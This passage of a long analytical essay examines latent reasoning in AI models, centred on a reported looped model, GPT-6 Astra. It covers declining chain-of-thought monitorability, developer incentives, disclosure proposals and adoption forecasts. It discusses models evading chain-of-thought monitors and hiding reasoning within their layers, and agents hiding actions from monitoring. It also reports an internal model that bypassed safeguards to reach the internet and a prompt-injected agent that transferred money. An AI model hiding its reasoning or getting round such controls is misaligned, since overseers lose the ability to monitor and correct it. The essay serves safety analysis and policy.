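$$373 \times \log_2 10 \approx 1{,}240 \text{ days}$$

or about 3.4 years. Even at the fast end of the interval, it should take a year and a half. GPT-5.5 and Astra both appeared in 2026.

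The 30-minute figure needs confirmation. Subramani doesn't say who measured it or how, and it seems to refer to competition mathematics, whereas the three minutes for GPT-5.5 is an estimate across many kinds of task. He found the 30-minute figure so hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement that he first suspected OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. To rule this out, he wrote many new questions himself.

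Several of them ask for a chemical element. Its atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of an inventor, and a city has named its airport after that inventor. Subramani described the city less and less directly, so that the model had to work out more steps in its head:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
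| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but Einstein's birthplace in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, with 540 attempts per model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Both models failed completely at decoding a short cipher.

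The test is small and informal, and Subramani chose the examples in the table because he found them instructive. But the differences are too large to be chance, and the new questions make contamination an unlikely explanation. The results also show the limits of a 30-minute horizon. Astra often gets questions wrong that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes, so its hidden skill at mathematics evidently doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning.

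### What OpenAI has said about monitorability

A model that gets better at reasoning without writing out its steps isn't necessarily concealing anything, but OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report published with the model, reports some decline in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Raschka, the card links most of the decline to shorter and less informative chains of thought. He adds that this doesn't show that looping is the cause, since any model that writes less gives an overseer less to read.

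On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examines how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and text written by other models affect monitorability. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so they used two proxies. One is how well a model performs without a chain of thought, which indicates how much reasoning it could leave out. The other is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, which indicates whether it could write something misleading. They found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain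 of thought. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The finding on control is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to reshape their chains of thought. But control may be the weaker of the two proxies. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some separate tests.

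The study partly contradicts the impression Pachocki's September post gave. He was right that monitorability was declining for reasons unrelated to architecture, since three of the four influences are not architectural. But his own team also found that architecture matters, and a bound on depth doesn't show how much it matters.

### Separating the loops from the base model

Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's jump. An ordinary transformer can use a stored fact only if the layers that store it come after the layers that identify what to look up. Suppose the link between Belgrade and its airport is stored around layer 30, but the model identifies the city as Belgrade only at layer 60. It then can't look up the airport until the next token. A looped model passes through layer 30 again and can look up the airport on that pass. If this is right, a second run through the same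 layers could help more with such questions than the same number of new layers, and total depth would be a poor guide to hidden reasoning.

Results from smaller looped models offer some support, since loops helped some of them combine stored facts and others do simple reasoning tasks. These gains are far too small to explain a jump from 0% to 70%, though success on a multi-step question can rise sharply when each step becomes slightly more reliable.

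Depth alone might also matter more than Pachocki's statement implies. If 1.3 times as many layers double the time horizon without a chain of thought, as Arike and his colleagues estimated, twice as many layers multiply it by

$$2^{\,\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

and raise GPT-5.5's three minutes to about 19. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published either model's depth, the estimate has confounders, and Arike expects loops to help less than new layers. But it removes the apparent contradiction between a modest increase in depth and a large increase in hidden reasoning.

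The other explanation is that Astra has a better base model. OpenAI attributes Astra's ability to greater intelligence, and draganover collects evidence that models whose base version predicts text better also do more without a chain of thought. Base models improved a lot over this period. thezvi reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data (lower is better), a score Microsoft places close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late November, reached 0.761.

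Looping itself can make a base model better, so the two explanations overlap. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper on looped mixture-of-experts models. With compute per token, parameter count and cache size held roughly constant, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach a given prediction error by 6.8 to 18%.

A rough calculation suggests that saving 18% of the compute accounts for little of OpenAI's progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, ten times the pre-training compute lowered log-perplexity from about 0.91 to 0.876. At that rate, an 18% saving would lower it by about 0.003. The difference between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly 0.06, about twenty times as much. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and returns may differ for newer models, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. If looping is an important cause of Astra's hidden reasoning,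 it probably works through the additional depth or the second chance to look up facts, and hardly at all through better prediction.

Subramani finds OpenAI's appeal to intelligence unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how greater intelligence would help. The model has to retrieve one fact, use it to find the next, and so on within a single pass, and something must have made this easier. A better base model could do so if it stored facts in more convenient layers or needed fewer layers for each step, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it does. The direct test would be to train one model with loops and one without on the same data until they predicted text equally well, then compare them with the chain of thought switched off. Until someone publishes a test like this at scale, the safest reading is that the loops and the better base model both contributed, in unknown proportions.

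### GPT-6.2 Astra and rival models

Monitorability declined further with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. thezvi thinks that monitors which see a model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects the chain of thought to lose most of its value as a safeguard. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted the new models as "very token-efficient". This benefits customers but leaves less text to monitor.

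None of this shows whether OpenAI added more loops. Log-perplexity also fell, and the November study suggests that this drop alone would increase hidden reasoning.

Even less is public about other companies. One reader of Arike's article recalled speculation from April and May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a looped model, partly because its score had jumped on a test of searching through graphs. The reader asked whether anyone had confirmed or refuted this. Alexander argues more generally that Anthropic could have released an ordinary model with 180 layers and nobody outside the company would have known or complained. Behavioural tests would be the obvious way to compare companies' models, but Subramani thinks it may be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning in text.

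### How the forecast stands

If The Information's report is right, OpenAI had moved some of its model's reasoning out of text at least seven months before the April 2027 date in *AI 2027*. This supports the premise that developers will be willing to make such a change, though only for a small step. OpenAI reportedly limited the change to keep the chain of thought legible, and it said publicly that it would deploy Astra with extra chain-of-thought monitoring. In *AI 2027*, the fictional developer OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning almost entirely.

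The technical premises have gained much less support. Looping avoids the training problem that Kokotajlo and colleagues described, but it does not make latent feedback more efficient to train. Arike wondered whether reinforcement learning now takes up enough of the training budget to make recurrent models worthwhile. That would be a good explanation if Astra used latent feedback. But a looped model has no sequential penalty in pre-training for post-training to outweigh, so its appearance is little evidence that reinforcement learning's share is large enough.

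Prediction markets are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Resolving the market with the weakest criterion based on Astra would require trusting an unnamed source, and the stricter markets depend on design details that OpenAI hasn't published. Even a market about observable behaviour can stay open past its due date. Leo Gao's market, which Subramani uses as a reference point for reasoning without a chain of thought, was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but still stood at 68% after Astra's release.

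The forecast of a neuralese breakthrough is still unconfirmed, and Astra brings its probable date forward only slightly. The forecast's warning about oversight has more support. If Astra can do half an hour of mathematics within a depth close to GPT-4's, models may become hard to monitor well before anyone makes long chains of vectors work. The better models get at reasoning within a single pass, the less developers would gain from adding latent feedback.

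## Whether developers will choose to go further

Even if a method for reasoning in vectors worked and saved money, a developer might delay or refuse to adopt it so that people could still read the model's reasoning. The small step reported for Astra is weak evidence about whether any company would accept the long chains of hidden reasoning in *AI 2027*.

### What readable reasoning is worth to a developer

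Developers read chains of thought to find faults in their models and tests. A model may fail a task because of a bug in the testing software, or pass because it memorised the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can often see this in the reasoning but not in the score. A developer that switched to vectors would lose this tool for improving its models, which would offset part of any gain.

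The text also helps to catch misuse. Attackers can plant instructions for AI agents on a web page. One agent that followed them wrote in its reasoning that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. A monitor that reads such a sentence can block the transfer. OpenAI also depends on text in training, since its deliberative alignment method teaches models to reason in writing about the company's safety rules.

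Customers' interest in visible reasoning is a weaker reason for developers to keep reasoning in words. Visible reasoning can show customers why a model misread an instruction and how to reword the request, and at least one heavy user moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for that reason alone. But OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from its customers since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from copying it. Customers who never see the original text would hardly notice if vectors replaced some of it.

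The safety case depends on two reasons a model might reveal its plans. On hard tasks, an ordinary transformer has to write down intermediate results. On easier tasks it doesn't have to, but it often does anyway out of habit. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit useful but not robust, because a model that knows it is being monitored might drop it. Latent feedback would remove the need to write, so overseers could rely only on the habit.

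Even today, models' need to write out their reasoning does not guarantee that monitors will catch dangerous behavior. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part within its layers, and some dangerous actions may take little reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend chain-of-thought monitoring in addition to other safeguards.

### What the 2025 joint paper asked for

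The paper by Korbak and colleagues, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a shared position among the leading developers. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon and the start-up Magic. None listed xAI or a Chinese developer as their employer. The authors include Pachocki, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and several people who later argued about Astra, among them Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the paper's four outside endorsers.

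They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They also discussed latent reasoning, citing Coconut and the looped model by Geiping and colleagues. They recommended that a developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought weigh whether to proceed and, if it releases the model, document the decision in the system card.

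Korbak and colleagues ask developers to deliberate and disclose, but leave them free to go ahead. They even warn against firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer. They also signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* accuses OpenAI of adopting a technique that its own researchers had identified as a risk fourteen months earlier. If the report about Astra is right, the accusation is literally true, but the paper didn't ask companies to avoid the technique. OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability, but not whether it changed the architecture or how it weighed the decision. It could reply that the request covers only models without a monitorable chain of thought, and that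 Astra still has one.

### What would push developers to switch

The most immediate attraction is lower cost. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, describes looping as a way to make models considerably more efficient, and Mint's opinion column *AI models that don't explain themselves* argues that OpenAI has started a dangerous race by pursuing that advantage. Both overstate how much anyone knows about Astra, because OpenAI hasn't said how much the reported loops save. The incentive is still real, because a company that answers a question with fewer tokens can charge less or keep the difference, which soon puts pressure on its rivals.

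Competition also makes restraint harder to sustain. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They say that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation in September put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

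From this, some people conclude that once neuralese offers a meaningful gain in ability, every developer will adopt it after fixing the most obvious behavioural problems. The release of Astra partly supports this view. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI acknowledged the loss of monitorability but was confident in releasing the model, partly because tests showed that it was less likely to try to evade its cybersecurity restrictions. So the company accepted weaker monitoring when other evidence about the model looked better.

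However, the argument omits the benefits of monitoring, which developers increasingly need to make use of their models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A company that can't tell what its agents intend may have to restrict or stop them, in which case a cheaper model wouldn't save it money. Pachocki expects progress in AI to be "increasingly" limited by confidence in monitoring. If he is right, a developer that gave up readable reasoning too early could progress more slowly than its rivals.

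This applies most strongly to a company's use of neuralese models for its own research, which is the use that matters in *AI 2027*. These agents work with the company's code and computers, so a hidden plan could do the most damage there. But a faster researcher would also be most valuable there, and outsiders would have the least information about what the models were doing.

### How large a gain would be enough

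Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the gain that would outweigh the loss of readable reasoning. A simple calculation with made-up inputs shows what such an estimate would need. Suppose a company spends $C$ a year on running its models and vectors save a fraction $g$ of that. Readable reasoning is worth $B$ a year to it for debugging and catching misuse, and a serious failure that a monitor might have prevented would cost it $H$. Switching pays as long as it raises the yearly chance of such a failure by less than

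$$p^* = \frac{gC - B}{H}$$

If $C$ is \$6 billion, $g$ is one third, $B$ is \$500 million and $H$ is \$30 billion, then $p^*$ is 5 percentage points. The company would profit from switching even if it added a 4% chance of disaster each year. If the disaster would cost the world as a whole \$300 billion, however, the switch would be worthwhile for society only if it added less than half a percentage point. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore accept a smaller gain for the same risk than society should want it to.

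The formula also shows why larger companies may be more tempted. The saving grows with the computing power they use, while the value of readable reasoning for debugging probably grows more slowly.

If the benefit is a more capable model rather than a cheaper one, the delays that companies have accepted for safety are a rough guide to how much progress they would give up. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve its successors. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he wants this second wait to be 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable, but Anthropic is asking for that only under a law that would bind its rivals too.

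If neuralese put a developer six months ahead, these precedents would give little reason to expect it to hold back alone. A developer that refuses an architecture also gives up more than one that delays a release, because the disadvantage lasts as long as competitors use the architecture. If the gain were worth only a few weeks, a developer seems quite likely to refuse it. Most of the measured gains from latent reasoning are still small enough that developers haven't had to decide whether to give up a large advantage.

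Developers may shift from reasoning in words to reasoning in vectors gradually, without ever facing a single choice. A developer could double the number of loops in one model and add a few latent steps to the next, and each change might look acceptable on its own. Korbak and colleagues suggested research into hybrid systems that keep some of the reasoning visible. Such systems could help overseers, but they could also make a gradual transition easier to justify.

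### What the leading developers have said

OpenAI has said the most, but its commitments are vague. In its system card for Astra, it promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it didn't define the limit. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributed the degradation so far to more intelligent models rather than to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think a deeper architecture could have contributed significantly.

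In September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave is that, as people now use the models, the models' reasoning is mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep its rule of not supervising the reasoning itself. He hopes to improve the chain of thought and to train monitors that also read a model's internal vectors.

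In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposes that developers meet shared safety criteria before crossing each capability threshold, and that the criteria for the first threshold focus on monitorability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman adds that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the near term. This is a stronger position than OpenAI held in September, and a company that acted on it would find it hard to justify long chains of hidden reasoning.

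But the proposed measure of capability is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki concedes perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. It would presumably also miss latent reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, so only the other evaluations could detect it.

OpenAI's position also allows for a later switch to neuralese. Pachocki's milestone for moving past a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which might read vectors directly. If such a tool worked, most of the safety case against neuralese would disappear, and OpenAI would have a principled reason to switch.

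Anthropic's recent announcements deal with timing and testing, and the company has made no known public commitment on latent reasoning. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model's training or release. Such a tester could in principle reject a model whose reasoning it couldn't follow.

The same is true of Google DeepMind, although its researchers have published work on both latent thinking and safety. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that the standard architecture is badly suited to tracking a changing situation, because each new input pushes the model's updated picture into a higher layer until no layers are left. They list latent thinking as one way around this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, developed the measure of hidden serial depth that safety researchers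 now use, but neither paper amounts to a product plan.

According to flyingpenguin, The Information's article about Astra noted that the 2025 joint paper, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had cited Geiping and colleagues' design. So researchers at all three companies had publicly discussed the technique more than a year before Astra. This doesn't show that Anthropic or Google DeepMind has tried it in a frontier model.

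### No known limit on serial depth

No publicly known law, company policy or industry agreement limits serial depth. The closest thing is a norm in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability methods provide similar insight.

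All else is rarely equal, because developers adopt a new architecture when it does something better. The Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. As an example of restraint, it describes a developer that rejects a slight gain in capability because the change would make the chain of thought much harder to read. The example leaves open what a developer should do about a large gain. A model with a few loops would arguably satisfy the norm anyway, because it would still need text for long problems.

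| Rule or proposal | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else equal | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, report serious incidents | Law |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents | Law |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Show sufficient safeguards before crossing capability thresholds | Proposal |
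| Amodei, 30 November | Let agencies or licensed testers block training or release | Proposal |

The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the code turns the kind of monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The filing could alert a regulator to a change in architecture, but it wouldn't restrict the change and need not become public. Diario TI notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first of its thresholds would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

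There is no limit, even though units exist for setting one. Sheffield and colleagues give 17,000 as the upper limit for open models and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. If developers agreed on a cap of 34,000, a model like Qwen3-235B, at about 7,800 per pass, could run all its layers four times before writing a token, or take four steps of latent feedback. The cap would allow modest looping but rule out neuralese in the sense of *AI 2027*.

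Such a cap would not stop agents from exchanging hidden information by sharing parts of their attention caches, which could add little depth, or stop a model from drifting into text that nobody understands. Developers would also have to agree on how to calculate depth and let someone check the result, which they don't do at present.

### How secrecy blurs the date

A company could test neuralese in a large model, then abandon it or use it internally, without telling anyone. Unlike readers of *AI 2027*, the public might not see a breakthrough as it happens. Three months after Astra's release, OpenAI still hasn't said clearly whether the model uses loops. Without the leak, outsiders would have had only ambiguous signs from the model's behaviour.

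Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a leading developer has already run a serious trial of latent feedback. If outsiders would have heard about such a trial with probability $d$, then hearing nothing changes the estimate to

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

The chance falls to about 2% if $d$ is 90%, but only to 15% if $d$ is 30%. The Astra leak shows that outsiders sometimes find out, but we can't tell from it how often they don't.

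Secrecy can make forecasts too early or too late. Prediction markets can reflect the arrival of neuralese only once it becomes public, if it ever does. Failed trials also stay hidden, so if two companies had spent a year on latent feedback and given up, forecasters wouldn't know that they should move their dates later.

It also affects willingness, because a developer that would hold back if its rivals did can't see whether they are doing so. Even a false rumour that a competitor has gone further could have much the same effect as the real rival in *AI 2027*, and may be enough to start the race that Pachocki said he wanted to prevent.

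Companies could disclose more without publishing their designs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how well monitors work with it. An audit in the same paper found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least some of this information.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the hidden serial depth of every general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes they never release. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, and employees could tell the evaluators if the figures were false. The proposal includes prototypes partly because a company can more easily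 abandon a design before investing heavily in it.

The proposal also offers a way to measure the tradeoff, which nobody has yet estimated. A company would compare a new method's effect on a model's overall score with its effect on the score without a chain of thought. Suppose that, in the past, models gained 6 points without a chain of thought for every 10 points overall. If a new architecture adds 5 points overall, the expected gain without a chain of thought is 3 points. If the actual gain is 9, it exceeds the trend by 6 points. Regulators or rival companies could then debate whether the 5-point overall gain justifies that much extra hidden reasoning.

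Redwood Research asks companies to disclose roughly how many researchers and what share of their research computing power they devote to architectures that allow more latent reasoning. A sharp rise in either figure would be the earliest public sign that a developer was seriously trying such architectures. No leading developer appears to publish these figures yet.

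## How long a new architecture takes to arrive, and which unknowns matter most

Even a company that wanted neuralese would need time to turn a promising paper into a working frontier model. Earlier changes in how developers build language models give a rough idea of how much, but the estimate depends heavily on when you start counting.

### Four ideas that arrived

Shazeer and colleagues at Google showed in January 2017 that a language model could use mixture-of-experts layers with thousands of sub-networks. Their model used a kind of network older than the transformer. The best-known transformer version, Switch Transformers, followed in January 2021. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that GPT-4, released that March, was a mixture-of-experts model, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was one.

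Hybrids with linear attention or state-space layers replace most of a transformer's attention with a linear recurrence, which takes less compute on long texts. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed linear attention for transformers in June 2020, and the state-space model Mamba appeared in December 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter hybrid that it compared with GPT-4o.

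*STaR* (March 2022), an early paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that led to the right answer. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) used full reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Looped layers go back to *Universal Transformers* (July 2018). Geiping and colleagues published their larger model in February 2025, and the report about Astra came in September 2026.

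| Idea | Early paper | Later paper | First reported use at or near the frontier | Lag from early paper | Lag from later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | January 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 (unconfirmed) | 74 months | 26 months |
| Linear-attention and state-space hybrids | June 2020 | December 2023 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 55 months | 13 months |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | March 2022 | February 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 30 months | 7 months |
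| Looped layers | July 2018 | February 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (unconfirmed) | 98 months | 19 months |

The median lag is about 65 months from the early papers and 16 months from the later, convincing ones. Neither is clearly the right one to use. People recognise a paper as convincing partly because the idea later succeeded, which makes the shorter lags look more predictable than they were. Companies can also be ahead of the literature. The press reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q* in November 2023, three months before *DeepSeekMath* came out, so OpenAI wasn't waiting for that paper.

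For neuralese, the choice of starting point matters even more. Simple recurrent networks date from around 1990, so counting from the earliest version of the idea is useless here. Coconut, from December 2024, is a more sensible start. Another candidate is BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway that keeps a recurrent memory and works through a problem in vectors, without writing out steps. Piacente (2026) reports in *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* that it solved 29.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding rules in coloured grids, at a cost of \$0.0007 per puzzle. It has only 150 million parameters, and its results were uneven. The third row of the next table assumes that someone shows a clear gain in a very large model in June 2027.

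| Clock starts with | Shortest lag (7 months) | Median (16) | Longest (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, December 2024 | July 2025 | April 2026 | February 2027 |
| BDH-CQ, September 2026 | April 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| A clear result at scale, June 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 | August 2029 |

Three of the four earlier ideas arrived within 24 months of the later paper. Coconut is now 24 months old, and nobody has reported latent feedback in a frontier model. The simplest explanation is that Coconut was less convincing, since it did worse than reasoning in text on mathematics, and much worse at 8 billion parameters. If so, the paper from which to count the months to full neuralese may not have been published yet.

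### Ideas that never arrived

A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Neural Turing Machines (October 2014) gave a network an external memory made of vectors, much like the memory banks in *AI 2027*. Capsule networks (October 2017), which Geoffrey Hinton backed, were meant to help models recognise how parts form a whole. DeepMind's RETRO (December 2021) let a language model look up passages in a huge database during pre-training. All three attracted a lot of attention, but no leading developer is known to have built a frontier model on any of them.

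Adding these three to the four successes lowers the share that arrived within 24 months from three in four to three in seven. Adding thirty more forgotten architectures would lower it to less than one in ten, and there is no principled rule for how many to include. The lags can therefore help us guess how soon an idea will arrive once it works at scale, but not whether it will work.

A lab can also adopt a new architecture and later drop it. MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Its engineers said their hybrid had looked as good as full attention in small tests but was worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Latent reasoning could easily have the same problem, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from small models.

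Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning arrived fastest. It needed no new architecture, so developers could apply it to models they already had. Adding latent feedback to a finished model would have some of the same advantage, but the model would also have to learn a new way to reason.

### Whether automated research shortens the lag

In *AI 2027*, automated researchers find the missing techniques. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is now better, and most of it comes from METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main public measurement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version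 of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord objects, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that without that jump the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR had other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

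Other measurements from 2026 point the same way but vary a lot:

- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.
- METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut the time open-source developers took on tasks by 18% in one group and 4% in another. Both intervals included no effect. Developers also kept some work out of the experiment, possibly the work on which AI helped most.
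- Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence.
- OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

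None of these figures measures how well AI invents architectures. The index METR used consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and a benchmark score rises the same way whether the improvement came from a new architecture, better data or many small fixes. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. The public version wouldn't reveal a new architecture if one was among the causes.

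One recent claim comes closer to invention. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a blog post in which Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators say that GPT-6 Astra directly set the weights of a Go-playing model. They also say that it fixed a bug in a small language model, and that the fix multiplied that model's score on a mathematics test by six. The models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

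AI could still plausibly help with architectures, because a researcher can test a new design in a small model within hours and get a clear score, and current systems do well at that kind of task. One Anthropic employee told METR that the company had found very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But researchers already have enough small experiments on neuralese and still need a method that works in large models, which takes big training runs to test. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times and isn't confident.

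A rough calculation shows how much time AI could save. Suppose that a new architecture would take 24 months, of which 14 are research and 10 are the final training run, safety tests and release. If AI speeds up only the research, the total becomes

$$\frac{14}{1.3} + 10 \approx 21, \qquad \frac{14}{2} + 10 = 17, \qquad \frac{14}{3} + 10 \approx 15 \text{ months}$$

for the low, central and high values that METR considered plausible. Doubling the pace of research saves seven months, not twelve.

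Faster research also improves ordinary models. If AI finds better ways to train reasoning in text, neuralese will have to outperform stronger models, and researchers may see less reason to look for it. Rodriguez estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic came a few months earlier than the comparable one in *AI 2027*, but neuralese has not appeared early as well, at least in public.

Many people nevertheless moved their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, writes that Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. Such an explosion would shorten every lag in this section. Mowshowitz takes the possibility seriously but thinks people have updated too much, and advises readers to be ready for things to still look mostly normal in 2029.

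### How much time the pauses cost

So far, the pauses have been short compared with the time that faster progress could save. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. Anthropic plans a longer delay of at least six weeks before its next pre-training run. If that delay lasts only six weeks, the two total less than two months, and they affect different companies. A year of progress at twice the old rate gains twelve months.

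Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps improve its successors could matter more, especially if a law extended it to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants after a large jump in capability. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, a pace of one every month or two. A 14-day wait would slow that cycle a little, since the previous model can keep working in the meantime. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, each new model might already have a successor in training before it was allowed to help.

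Security problems may slow neuralese more by making developers less willing to adopt it than by interrupting their work for days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this. A company that has just learned of such a flaw has more reason to keep its models' reasoning readable.

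### A worked forecast for full neuralese

Take the question of whether, by 31 December 2028, a leading developer will be using a model that reasons in long chains of latent feedback for real work, and the public will know it. A single unnamed source doesn't count as knowing. The date is 25 months away. Four things have to happen, and each probability below assumes that the steps before it have happened:

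$$P = P(\text{beats text}) \times P(\text{pays}) \times P(\text{adopted}) \times P(\text{known})$$

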